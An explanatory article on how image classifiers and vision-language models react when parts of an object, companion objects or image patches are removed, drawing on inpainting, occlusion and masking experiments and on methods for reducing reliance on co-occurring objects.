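# How image classifiers respond when parts of an object are missing

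## What it means for part of an object to be missing

An image classifier is a computer model that gives an image a score for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "ballplayer", "tennis racket" or "golden retriever". The label with the highest score is its prediction. The best of these models name the contents of ordinary photographs accurately, but their accuracy on intact photographs does not reveal what the predictions depend on. Researchers try to find out by removing things from the image, such as erasing a baseball player's glove or covering a dog's legs, and running the model again. Sometimes the label stays the same without things that most people would call essential, and sometimes a small edit changes it. These experiments raise a question that psychologists asked about human vision long before such models worked well: whether recognising an object means recognising an organised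 whole, or just collecting enough separate signs of it.

### From image to label

The raw scores, called logits, can be any numbers, positive or negative. A classifier turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all of them. Adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the gaps between scores matter. When all but two labels have negligible probability, the probability of the higher-scoring label is about 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between their two scores. A gap of 3 gives about 0.95, a gap of 1 about 0.73 and a gap of 0 one half. A label can therefore become less probable because its own score fell or because another label's score rose.

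Much of the research uses models trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs sorted into categories. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The annual competition described there used 1,000 of those categories, with photographs from Flickr and other search engines and exactly one correct label for each image. The version in common use has over a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until the correct label tends to score highest.

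Each photograph has only one label, even if it shows several objects. A photograph of a canoe often includes a paddle, and "paddle" is also one of the 1,000 labels. Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from more than one class. The label "canoe" doesn't show where the canoe ends and the paddle begins, or that a canoe has a hull. Anything that helps predict the right label, including the paddle, is useful in training.

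Most of the experiments use one of two designs. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters over the whole image. Each layer combines neighbouring outputs from the previous layer, so units in late layers draw on a much larger area of the image than units in early ones. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and adds a position embedding, a second list of numbers that marks where the patch came from. Attention then relates every token to every other, however far apart their patches are, and an extra token gathers the result, from which the model computes its scores.

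Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that a CNN has locality and two-dimensional neighbourhood structure built into each layer, whereas a ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from scratch. This difference affects how each design responds to a missing region of the image, but it does not determine whether either one uses the arrangement of an object's parts. A CNN can combine neighbouring pixels without using the position of a head relative to a tail, and a ViT that receives position information may not use it.

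### What goes missing, and how

A picture can lack a part of the object, a companion object, or the background. A part is a named piece of the object itself, such as a dog's leg or an aeroplane's wing. A companion object is separate from the labelled object but usually appears with it, like a baseball player's glove. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, call all three "cues", a useful term for any image feature that raises a label's score, whether or not it belongs to the object.

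To a person, the three losses are quite different. A ballplayer is still complete after putting down his glove, but a dog without a leg is not. If a model stops predicting "ballplayer" when the glove is removed, it was relying on context, and this reveals little about how it represents the player's body. The boundaries are not always clear, though. ImageNet has the label "car wheel" as well as several labels for cars, and Kisel and colleagues list this pair, like "space bar" and "computer keyboard", among the classes where one is a part of the other. They also list "microphone" and "stage" as classes that mostly occur together. A baseball uniform could count as a part of the ballplayer or as a companion object, and the choice strongly affects how to interpret a model's response when the uniform is missing.

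There are also four common ways to get an image of an object with a part missing. Inpainting fills an erased region with plausible surroundings, so the content seems never to have been there. *Interactive Classification for Deep Learning Interpretation* (Cabrera, Hohman and colleagues, 2018) presents a browser tool that does this, and the ballplayer without a glove is one of its cases. Occlusion covers part of the object with something else in front of it. Blanking out replaces a region with flat grey, black or a blur. Finally, a photographer can find an object that lacks the part, such as the car without wheels in a scrapyard that Kisel and colleagues mention as an exception.

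These methods test different things. A dog with a leg inpainted away has three legs, while a dog behind a fence has four, one of them hidden. It would be odd to fault a model for treating the two alike, or for treating them differently, without saying which was wanted. Blanking out a part can also change a prediction because of the filler rather than the lost content, an effect researchers call missingness bias. Inpainting depends on how well the image generator works. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used one to replace seals with boats in 44 drone photographs, but only 20 of the edits contained a plausible boat. Real objects with a part missing avoid both problems, but they are rare, and there is seldom a photograph of the same object intact for comparison.

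The method of removal can change the result substantially. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), a classifier still correctly labelled 26.4% of bird photographs after the whole bird was replaced with a blur, compared with 13.3% for grey and 8.9% for inpainting.

### Measuring the effect

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes after an edit. Loss of confidence is the fall in the probability of the original label, so it also captures effects that don't change the label. In an example from *Interaction as Explanation* (2024), a photograph of a golden retriever kept its label after masking, but the confidence fell to 0.49. Further masking changed the label to "labrador retriever", with a confidence of 0.83. Confidence can also rise after a removal, as it did for a coffee mug in the same trials.

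The two measures are most useful together. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues tested a seal detector, a model that also locates the animals, so they counted a flip when no detection remained. When they painted the seals out, 36 of 44 images flipped (82%). When they kept the seals and replaced the background, 42 of 660 composites flipped (6.4%), and confidence fell by an average of only 0.031. For this detector, the animal matters far more than the scene. The result doesn't show which parts of the animal matter, because the team removed whole seals.

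Flip rates are hard to compare across labels because whether a label flips depends on both how much score it loses and how close the next-highest score was. More than a tenth of ImageNet's 1,000 labels are dog breeds, so a golden retriever has many close alternatives, and a small loss of score can change its label to another breed. A label with no close alternative can lose much more without flipping. Wang and Lu therefore measure the drop in raw score, which is the original label's score on the full image minus its score with the cue removed. They note that this drop can be large even when the label doesn't change.

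### Two hypotheses

Two accounts of what a classifier does make sense of these measurements in different ways.

On the cue-adding hypothesis, the model sums the evidence from separate cues. A wheel and a saddle each add evidence for "bicycle", and the sum is the same wherever in the picture they lie. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes a network, BagNet, that works this way. BagNet computes evidence for every label from each small patch of the image separately, averages the evidence over all patches to get the scores, and applies softmax. It has no access to the spatial relations between patches. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct label was still among its five highest-scoring ones for 87.6% of ImageNet images.

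Brendel and Bethge point out that, for a model of this kind, a picture of only five unconnected wheels would carry more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. The evidence can also come from outside the object. BagNets often identify the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers in the training photographs hold up their catch.

Under the configuration hypothesis, the model represents how the parts are arranged, and this arrangement contributes to the label in addition to the parts themselves. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) defines configural processing broadly, as any computation in which the precise arrangement of parts affects how a system represents an object's appearance or identity.

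*Recognition-by-Components* (Biederman, 1987) gives the classic account of how people recognize objects from arranged parts. In this theory, people divide an object at its deep concavities into simple volumes such as cylinders, blocks and cones, which Biederman called geons. He thought about 36 geons would suffice. People then match the geons and the relations between them against memory. The relations are essential to the theory, since a cylinder with a curved handle is a cup if the handle is on the side and a pail if it goes across the top.

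Recognition-by-components also predicts that people will recognize objects well despite missing parts, since two or three geons in the right relations are usually enough to identify an object. Biederman reports an experiment in which 48 people named line drawings after seeing each for a tenth of a second. When objects that need six or nine components to look complete appeared with only three or four, people were almost 90% accurate. *Empirical Analyses and Connectionist Modeling of Real-Time Human Image Understanding* (Biederman, Blickle and colleagues, 1988) adds that people named the partial drawings more slowly than the complete ones.

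That result is easy to overinterpret because the parts that remained were nearly always the largest. The aeroplane with three of its nine parts, for example, still had its fuselage and both wings in their proper places. Someone who identified the fuselage and wings but ignored their arrangement would also have done well.

### An invented ballplayer

The same difficulty arises with classifiers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a classifier that only adds up cues gives "ballplayer" a score of 7 for a photograph, with 3 for the uniform, 2 for the field, 1 for the glove, 0.5 for the ball and 0.5 for the base. The only other plausible label scores 4, and the edits don't change that score.

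| What the picture shows | Score of "ballplayer" | Score of the rival | Probability of "ballplayer" | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 7 | 4 | 0.95 | ballplayer |
| No glove, ball or base | 5 | 4 | 0.73 | ballplayer |
| No glove, ball, base or uniform | 2 | 4 | 0.12 | the rival |

The first edit removes three of the most typical objects in baseball, but the label stays the same. The model is built only to add up evidence, and the uniform and the field still outweigh the evidence for the rival label. An observer might mistake this for the model recognizing the player as a whole and filling in the missing parts. Removing the uniform as well changes the label, which makes the model look brittle, though it is still adding evidence in the same way.

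Classifying an object correctly when a part is missing does not alone show that a model recognises wholes. A model that only adds up separate cues can also do this if enough cues remain, and photographs contain many. Misclassifying the object does not show that a model ignores how parts are arranged, either. A model that represents their arrangement could reasonably stop choosing "cup" when the handle is removed, because a bare cylinder fits several other objects equally well.

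### Tests that could tell the hypotheses apart

The most direct test of whether a model relies on the arrangement of parts is to rearrange them without removing any. The invented model that only adds up points for cues would give a cut-up and shuffled ballplayer the same 7 points as the intact one, provided that the cutting didn't damage the cues. A model that relies on arrangement should give the shuffled ballplayer a lower score.

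Another approach checks whether the effects of removals add up. For a cue-adder, the drop in score after removing several things together equals the sum of the drops after removing each alone. The drops in probability need not add up this way. In the invented case, removing the glove, the ball and the base one at a time lowers the probability by about 0.07, 0.03 and 0.03, a total of 0.13, but removing all three together lowers it by 0.22. An experimenter who looked only at probabilities would wrongly conclude that the model's cues interact.

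Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary CNNs score an image by adding up cues from its separate regions. They replaced a quarter of each image with patches of flat average colour, first one patch at a time and then all at once, and correlated the sum of the individual drops in score with the joint drop. VGG-16, an older CNN, showed few interactions between image regions more than 30 pixels apart, which is close to what pure addition would produce. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interactions. This is evidence against pure addition in those networks, but it does not show that they use the arrangement of parts. A model could fail the test because it requires a wheel and a frame together, even if their positions have no effect on its score. Brendel and Bethge restrict the prediction that the drops will add up to models that combine their cues linearly.

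Experimenters can also show one part by itself, or too many copies of it. If a classifier simply adds up evidence from separate parts, its score for "bicycle" should be high for a lone wheel and rise with each further wheel, which should not happen if it represents how the parts are arranged. The lone wheel is the weaker test of the two, since even a person will guess "bicycle" from a wheel when the list of permitted answers is short.

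Finally, a model may recognise an object without detecting that a part is missing. People who recognise a dog with three legs can usually also report that a leg is missing. An ordinary classifier cannot report this, because its fixed list of labels contains "golden retriever" but not "golden retriever without a leg". A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, can at least be asked whether a leg is missing.

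## A baseball player without a glove and a tennis racket without a player

Cabrera and colleagues built a web page where a user could inpaint part of a photograph and see the classifier's new labels almost at once. The page listed the five highest-scoring labels before and after the edit.

Users could choose between two inpainting algorithms. Telea's algorithm works inwards from the edge of the gap and estimates each missing pixel from its known neighbours. PatchMatch, which gave better results but needed a server, copies in similar patches from elsewhere in the photograph. Unlike current image generators, neither algorithm generates new content, so both fill a gap in a baseball field with more of the field. The page then ran SqueezeNet or MobileNet, two CNNs small enough to run in a browser.

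### Three edited photographs

One photograph shows a baseball player with a glove throwing a ball to a base. The network's top two labels for it were "baseball" and "ballplayer". A user erased the ball, the glove and the base, and brown dirt filled the gaps. The network still recognised a baseball player, though the probabilities shifted.

Another photograph shows cars passing boats moored at a dock, and its top label was "dock". The label changed to "ocean liner" after a user replaced the masts of a couple of the boats with sky. The user had erased only parts of companion objects, the boats, and left the dock untouched. Cabrera and colleagues also mention, without showing the picture, a label that changed from "water bottle" to "concert" when a user erased a person.

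The ballplayer photograph is enough to show that this network does not need a glove, a ball or a base to recognise a baseball player, and the dock photograph shows that a few masts can decide a label. But Cabrera and colleagues presented these cases because they were surprising, so we can't tell from them how often either result occurs. We also can't tell why the label changed. If "dock" was only slightly ahead of "ocean liner", almost any edit might have reversed the order, including one to an irrelevant patch of road. A proper test would erase such a patch for comparison, and would do this in many photographs.

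No published study seems to have repeated these edits on current models, so it is unknown whether a modern network would still predict "ballplayer" or stop predicting "dock".

Salient ImageNet, a University of Maryland project, provides some evidence about which cues kept the ballplayer's label in place. It asked people to judge whether the regions of ImageNet photographs that most strongly activate a particular feature inside a network belong to the main object or the background. Five people judged one such feature for the ballplayer class. Two chose the main object, and one of them specified the player's legs and body. Three chose the background, and their explanations mention the ground and the clay, although one of the three wrote that most of the images focus on ballplayers, which fits "main object" better. The highlighted regions probably included both the legs and the dirt around them.

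The player's body, his legs and the clay all remained after the edit, and the inpainting added some dirt. This feature comes from a different network, so it can only suggest what SqueezeNet or MobileNet used. Still, the ground plausibly helped. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points across models when objects were cut out of their natural surroundings and placed on black, white or noisy backgrounds. The models still relied mainly on the object.

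### The tennis racket

In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) studied the opposite kind of case and counted how often the model's answer flipped. They used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined the objects of 80 categories. They trained ResNet18, a CNN, to give a separate yes or no for each category, so the labels don't compete as they do in an ImageNet classifier. A flip means that a "yes" became a "no" or the reverse.

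The model detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in images with people but only 41.2% in images without people. When the team covered the people with grey boxes and left the racket visible, the prediction for "tennis racket" changed 63% of the time. The grey boxes themselves can change a classifier's predictions, but that can't explain most of this effect, because hiding one object changed the prediction for another only 10% of the time on average.

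SPIRE, a method from Plumb and colleagues, begins by sorting images into four splits. "Both" has images with a racket and a person, "Just Main" has rackets without people, "Just Spurious" has people without rackets, and "Neither" has the rest. Erasing or pasting in one object moves an image from one split to another. For example, erasing the person from an image in Both moves it to Just Main.

The recall gap is the accuracy on Both minus the accuracy on Just Main, and it measures how much more often the model detects a racket when a person is also present. For the racket it is 86.6 − 41.2 = 45.4 points. The hallucination gap is the accuracy on Neither minus the accuracy on Just Spurious, and it measures how much more often the model wrongly detects a racket when a person is present. For the racket it is only 0.5 points, but it still matters because more than half of COCO's images contain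 a person and only 3% contain a racket. Just Spurious is so large that it accounted for roughly 40% of the model's errors on rackets, even though accuracy on it was 99.5%.

The team measured both gaps on unedited photographs. A model trained on images with grey boxes could learn to do well on such images while still depending on people in ordinary photographs. But natural photographs with and without people also differ in other ways. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, noticed that skateboards without a person appear from more varied viewpoints, which alone could make them harder to recognise. Edited images keep everything else the same but contain artefacts. For the racket, both methods support the same conclusion, which makes it much more convincing than either would alone.

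Rackets without people are also scarce, since 99% of the COCO images with a racket include a person. When a split had fewer than 30 images, the team added photographs from Google Images until it had at least 30. If Just Main had only 30, the margin of error on the 41.2% would be about 18 points either way, which is still far smaller than the gap.

A popular alternative to counting is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels whose small changes would most affect a label's score. Plumb and colleagues tested a model on a photograph of a tennis player. It stopped detecting the racket when they removed the person, but still detected a racket when they removed the racket instead. From the saliency map for that photograph, a reader could easily conclude that the model was ignoring the person. A saliency map describes the effect of tiny changes to the pixels, which can be very different from the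 effect of removing a whole object.

### Why one label survived

Both experiments removed companion objects and left the labelled object in view. One difference is that the tennis experiment removed more of the rest of the photograph. A glove, a ball and a base cover little of a photograph, and removing them still leaves a person in baseball clothes on a baseball field. Hiding everyone in a tennis photograph removes the clothes, the pose and the arm holding the racket, and leaves a small, thin object and whatever is visible of the court.

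The other difference is in the training images. The COCO figures give a rough estimate of how much a person should matter to a model that simply adds up evidence. About 3% of images contain a racket, 54% contain a person, and 99% of those with a racket contain a person, so about 53% of the images without a racket contain a person. A person is therefore about 1.9 times as likely to appear in an image with a racket as in one without (99% against 53%). Images with a racket are also about 47 times less likely to have no people in them (1% against 47%).

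On the logarithmic scale that classifiers use for scores, the presence of a person adds about 0.6 to the racket's score and the absence of one subtracts about 3.9, so removing the person lowers the score by about 4.5. A racket that had a probability of 0.95 next to its player would have about 0.18 alone, and the classifier would no longer report it. These numbers are approximate, because the 99% is rounded and the calculation assumes that the evidence from the person is independent of the rest. But they show that a model could detect the racket's shape clearly and still reject it. On COCO, rejecting it would usually be correct, since a racket-like shape with nobody near it is usually something else.

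ImageNet gives each image a single label, so it doesn't record how many photographs of ballplayers include a glove. But batters don't wear fielders' gloves, and the ball is often out of the frame, so many of the training photographs presumably lack one or the other. A network that required a glove to recognize a ballplayer would have made far more mistakes in training than one that relied on the uniform.

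How often two objects appear together only partly explains whether a model relies on one to identify the other. Plumb and colleagues found 29 pairs of objects for which hiding one changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. One of the pairs is toothbrush and person, even though people are no more common in images with a toothbrush than in COCO as a whole. Perhaps something as thin as a toothbrush is easier to identify next to a mouth. The researchers also trained models on small sets of images, controlling how often two objects appeared together. For 5 of the 13 pairs they tried, the models did almost as well without the usual companion, even when the two objects had nearly always appeared together in training.

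The dependence can also be negative. A cat in the picture made the model less likely to report a tie. Cats appear in 4% of COCO's images but only 1% of those with a tie.

The ballplayer and racket experiments also used different networks, edits and kinds of label, so the comparison between them is not controlled. Erasing the ballplayer and checking whether the network still detects the baseball would match the racket experiment more closely.

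### Changing what appears together

If models learn to depend on an object's companions because they appear together in training, then training on images that show them apart should help. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, tried this with inpainting. They first measured the problem in a COCO classifier. From a photograph of a desk, for example, they would make one copy without the keyboard, one without the monitor, and so on for every object small enough to erase. Every copy that still has the keyboard should get a higher "keyboard" score than the copy without it. In 34% of cases, at least one did not. In 24% of cases, the copy without the object scored higher than the average of the copies that still had it.

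They then retrained the classifier on images from which they had erased a random object, and the two rates fell slightly, to 32% and 22%. When they also added the correct ordering of the copies to the training objective, the rates fell to 25% and 14%. Performance on ordinary COCO images was unchanged. This second method trained the model on almost exactly what the test measures, so natural photographs are a better test of it. On a set of 1,071 photographs of objects in unusual situations, mean average precision rose from 0.50 to 0.54 with random erasing alone, but only to 0.52 with the ordering added. (This score is 1 if the model ranks every image with an object above every image without it.) In a smaller experiment, which trained only on images with several objects, the ordering method scored higher, with 0.51 against 0.49 for random erasing alone.

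The title of their paper refers to segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. For one segmentation model, the overlap between the predicted and the real sidewalk was 0.67 in images with cars and 0.40 in images without them.

Singh and colleagues changed how the network learns without altering the images. Their example is skis, which appear with a person in 2,209 training images and without one in 29. Their method splits the network's final features into two halves. When a training image has skis but no person, one half is held at its recent average value and is not trained, so the other half has to learn to recognise skis without a person. The method also weights these rare images more heavily, by a factor of the square root of 2,209 / 29, or about 8.7.

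Later evidence for this method is mixed. *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021) tried to reproduce it, including on pairs of attributes rather than objects. For the attribute "tree" in images without its usual companion "tail", the original work reported a rise from 36.5 to 55.0, but the reproduction found a fall from 42.7 to 41.1. Plumb and colleagues tried the method on COCO with many pairs of objects at once, and it made their model slightly worse.

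SPIRE returns to editing the images, but calculates how many to edit. Suppose half of 200 training images contain a racket, half contain a person, and 90% of those with a person also contain a racket. The Both group then has 90 images, Just Main has 10, Just Spurious has 10 and Neither has 90. The edits are meant to make rackets equally common in images with and without people.

If p is the share of images with a person that also have a racket, the method makes each kind of edit with probability (2p − 1) / 2p. For p = 0.9, this is 0.8 / 1.8, or about 0.44, which is 40 of the 90 images. The method therefore erases the person from 40 images in Both and the racket from 40. It also pastes a racket into 40 images from Neither and a person into 40. The originals stay in the training set. Erasing people and pasting rackets each add 40 images to Just Main, which grows from 10 to 90. Just Spurious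 grows in the same way.

| Split | Racket | Person | Original images | After random erasing | After SPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | yes | yes | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Just Main | yes | no | 10 | 55 | 90 |
| Just Spurious | no | yes | 10 | 55 | 90 |
| Neither | no | no | 90 | 110 | 90 |

Random erasing, the approach of Shetty and colleagues, reduces the correlation between people and rackets but doesn't eliminate it. Afterwards, 62% of the images with a person have a racket (90 of 145), compared with 33% of those without (55 of 165). With SPIRE, both figures are 50%. Half of the images with a grey box also have a racket, as do half of those with a pasted object, so the model can't use traces of editing as a new cue.

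In tests with eight pairs of objects, SPIRE produced more accurate models than five earlier methods when the correlation was strong, whether positive or negative. On the whole of COCO, with all 29 pairs at once, the improvement was small. Average precision rose from 46.2 to 47.3 on a balanced mix of images, where the companion object is no help, and fell from 64.1 to 63.7 on the ordinary mix. The recall gap, averaged over different detection thresholds, shrank by 14% and the hallucination gap by 28%. The recall gap for the tennis racket shrank by about 31%.

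The method did far better at telling runways from streets. Before the repair, removing the aeroplanes from an image of a runway changed the prediction 50.7% of the time. The repair raised average precision on the balanced mix from 48.9 to 83.2 and lowered it by about two points on the original mix.

### Companion objects and current models

These experiments used CNNs that are now old, and newer models have trained on far more images. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on more images solves the problem. For each COCO category, they worked out which other objects appear with it more or less often than chance would predict, then compared how well models did on photographs of it with typical and atypical objects. All five families of models they tested did worse when the other objects were atypical, by 5.4 to 11.0 points. OpenCLIP, which trained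 on about two billion captioned images, had the largest gap. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million, had a gap of 9.5. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear.

Photographs that show an object alongside unusual ones might be harder for some other reason, so the team also generated artificial scenes, including some that paired objects never seen together in COCO. People named the main object in 98.3% of the scenes where it appeared alone and 97.3% of those with a never-seen pairing. For a classifier built on DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, the figure fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. The objects were therefore still recognisable, and the unfamiliar pairings affected the model much more than they affected people.

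The paper's repair method pastes objects that are unlikely to appear with the main object into the training images. It cut the DINOv3 classifier's gap on the artificial scenes from 22.2 points to about zero, but the gap on real photographs only fell from 5.5 to 3.9. An existing method that ignores how unlikely the pasted objects are did slightly better on the photographs, cutting the gap to 3.7. The result on photographs is the better guide because the training images also included some scenes from the generator that made the artificial test scenes.

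Most recent work on vision-language models erases an object, leaves the objects that usually accompany it in place, and asks the model whether the erased object is there. This is the reverse of hiding the tennis player. *ReactBench* (2026) does this with pairs of objects that often appear together. Its questions range from direct ones to ones worded as if the missing object were present.

A model may answer "yes" to such a question because it infers the object from its companions, because it answers "yes" to most questions, or because the edit left traces. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, separate these causes by also asking about an unrelated object that is absent from the same edited image. They subtract the error on this question from the error on the erased object, and call the difference the model's reliance on context. As a further check, they made placebo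 edits for two models, which changed the answers only about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

Across 18 models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.78 with how often a model reported absent objects in unedited COCO photographs. The correlation was almost the same (0.77) after controlling for each model's general tendency to answer "yes", which is good evidence that the edits measure something real. On another set of photographs, which other researchers had collected because they mislead such models, the tendency to answer "yes" was the better predictor.

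The choice of inpainting program might also affect the results. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) tested this in a related experiment, which removed objects from scenes and compared how much the descriptions by 19 vision-language models and by people changed. Two very different inpainting programs gave the same main results. The models were more sensitive than people to an object's size and central position, and less sensitive to whether it was a person.

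*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents PURGE, a method meant to remove the dependence from an already trained model. PURGE trains the model to keep its correct answers on images where the object is visible, and to answer "yes" less often on images where only the usual surroundings remain. The baseline model reported the missing object in 56% to 65% of test images, depending on how the images were made. After PURGE, the rate was between 12% and 23%.

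The starting rate is surprisingly high. Mohammad and Younis used sets of COCO questions, 80% of them about objects that were absent from photographs containing the things they usually appear with. A randomly chosen model got only 7.8% of the questions wrong, and 28.7% of similar questions about OpenImages photographs. They used different models and unedited photographs, and PURGE's test images came from the same procedures as its training images, so PURGE's figures probably overstate how often such errors happen in ordinary use. Leftover outlines of the erased objects probably don't explain the high rate, because it was 61.2% when the object was blanked out and 64.8% when inpainting filled the gap.

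The treated models improved without simply answering "no" to everything. On a standard test in which about half of the objects are present, one of them, LLaVA-1.6, went from answering "yes" 37.3% of the time to 48.1%, and it found far more of the objects that were there. On *Causal-HalBench* (2025), a separate benchmark that uses inpainting to break up familiar combinations of objects, its rate of reporting absent objects fell from 12.9% to 3.2%. On a third benchmark, with 2,400 questions, the treatment corrected 464 wrong answers and made 18 right ones wrong. The new errors were mostly about small, distant or heavily hidden objects, where the surroundings had probably been useful.

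## Blanking out patches in convolutional networks and vision transformers

Plumb and colleagues hid the tennis players behind grey boxes, but the boxes then became part of the image. Every experiment that blanks out part of an image has this problem. Pixels can't be deleted from the middle of an image the way a word can be deleted from a sentence. A CNN needs a value at every position, so the experimenter has to choose one for each hidden pixel.

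Experimenters usually fill the blanked-out patches with black, grey (the average colour of the training images), a random colour, random noise or blur. Black is popular because an input near zero seems neutral, although Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that zero has no special status in a network that adds its own constants to its inputs. Black and grey patches also create sharp edges against the photograph, and some of a CNN's filters respond strongly to edges. Noise resembles a texture. Blur has softer edges but leaves some of what the experimenter meant to remove. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell a photograph's label after blurring all of it.

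### Mazes, crosswords and cartons

To measure missingness bias, Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S of similar size on ImageNet. They divided each of 10,000 validation images into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more patches in three orders: at random, most salient first, and least salient first. A patch's salience was its average value on a ResNet-50's saliency map, where values tend to be higher in the foreground. They painted the removed patches black for the ResNet and deleted the corresponding tokens for the ViT.

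When half of the patches were blacked out at random, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated on a few labels unrelated to the photographs, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A photograph covered in scattered black squares looks a bit like a crossword. The ResNet labeled a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black, while the ViT either kept the label "flatworm" or changed it to "sea slug". Over the whole set of images, the ViT's predictions stayed spread almost evenly across the labels.

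The ResNet's flip rate rose quickly in all three orders, even when the least salient patches were removed first. In a similar test, Balasubramanian and Feizi (*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2022) found that blacking out the least salient patches first changed 39.2% of a ResNet-50's predictions, averaged over all amounts of removal from none to the whole image.

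Jain and colleagues also checked whether the new labels were at least related to the old ones, using WordNet, a hierarchy of English words in which two breeds of dog are close together and a dog and a carton are far apart. Among the images whose label changed, the ResNet's new labels were mostly unrelated to the old ones by the time a quarter of the image was black, while the ViT's remained related.

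A similar bias appeared when the patches were filled with the average colour, one random colour per image, or a random colour for every pixel. It was weaker with blur and when the black squares were very large. Other CNNs, including VGG-16 and Inception-v3, also had the bias.

This matters for any attempt to find out which parts of an image a CNN uses. LIME, a popular tool for this, blanks out many random combinations of regions and fits a linear model that predicts the label's score from the regions still visible. Each region's weight in this model is meant to measure its importance. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight filler colours, and the lists of most important regions agreed hardly more than random lists would. When they blacked out the regions that LIME had ranked highest, the predictions flipped about as often as when they blacked out random regions. A label change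 after blacking out a dog's head is therefore little evidence that the network relied on the head.

### Deleting tokens instead of pixels

A ViT doesn't need the filler because its attention layers accept any number of tokens. The experimenter converts the complete image into tokens, adds position embeddings, then deletes the tokens for the unwanted patches and passes the rest to the attention layers. The remaining tokens keep their position embeddings, which encode where each patch was in the original image.

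An attention layer computes a match score s between each token and every token in the list. The weight a token gives to token j is e^(s_j) divided by the sum of e^(s) over all tokens, and its new content is the weighted average of all the tokens' contents. Suppose three patches have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the experimenter deletes the third token before the first layer, the other two weights become 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. If the experimenter paints the third patch black instead, its token stays in the list, gets some of the weight and adds the content of a black square to the average.

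Deleting tokens is less precise than erasing individual pixels. When an edit covers only part of a patch, Jain and colleagues delete the whole token, so the model loses slightly more of the image than intended, and the outline of a dog's leg becomes jagged, with 16-pixel steps. The position embeddings of the remaining tokens also still show, in principle, where the hole is.

Deleting tokens may not remove the bias in every ViT. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested a ViT-B/16 on three sets of medical images. In one example, the model correctly predicted "tumor" for a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. They measured the bias, as Jain and colleagues did, by comparing how often the model predicts each label before and after masking. If p is a label's share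 of the predictions on whole images and q is its share on masked ones, the bias is the sum of q × ln(q / p) over all labels. It is zero when masking leaves the shares unchanged.

On at least one of the three sets, the bias was still 0.15 when the researchers excluded the missing patches from attention, which has the same effect as deleting their tokens. For a model that predicts two labels equally often on whole images, a bias of 0.15 would mean predicting one of them for about 77% of the masked images. Retraining on masked images brought the bias below 0.03 on all three sets. However, a model should predict "healthy" more often when a tumour is masked, so some of the measured bias may be a correct response to lost evidence. Still, Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

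Their remedy corrects the network's output without changing the network. It multiplies the list of scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each, choosing the numbers so that predictions on masked images match those on the whole images. This worked well, which suggests that the scores still contained the evidence for the right label and the filler had mostly shifted them. But the correction can't be used to test whether removing a part changes the label, because it is designed to keep the prediction the same.

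### Masking every layer of a CNN

Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking to give CNNs something comparable. It runs the network only on the visible part of the image by passing a mask through the network together with the image. The mask is 1 at every visible position and 0 at every hidden one.

Before each convolution, the method sets the hidden positions to zero. It then fills a narrow border just inside the hidden region, giving each position there the average value of its visible neighbours. It repeats this until the border is as wide as the filter. Without this step, the sudden change from photograph to zero would activate the filters that respond to edges. After the convolution, an output position counts as visible if at least one of its inputs was visible. A ResNet normally averages its features over the whole image near the end of the network, but the method averages only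 over the visible positions.

With layer masking, a ResNet-50 kept more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet when up to half of each image's patches were removed at random. The table shows flip rates averaged over all amounts of removal, for a standard ResNet-50 and for one whose training included images with grey areas.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Removal method | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
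|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Black | 80.7% | 64.1% | 39.2% |
| Standard | Grey | 74.7% | 60.7% | 35.2% |
| Standard | Layer masking | 39.2% | 48.9% | 25.9% |
| With grey areas | Black | 32.9% | 36.8% | 16.9% |
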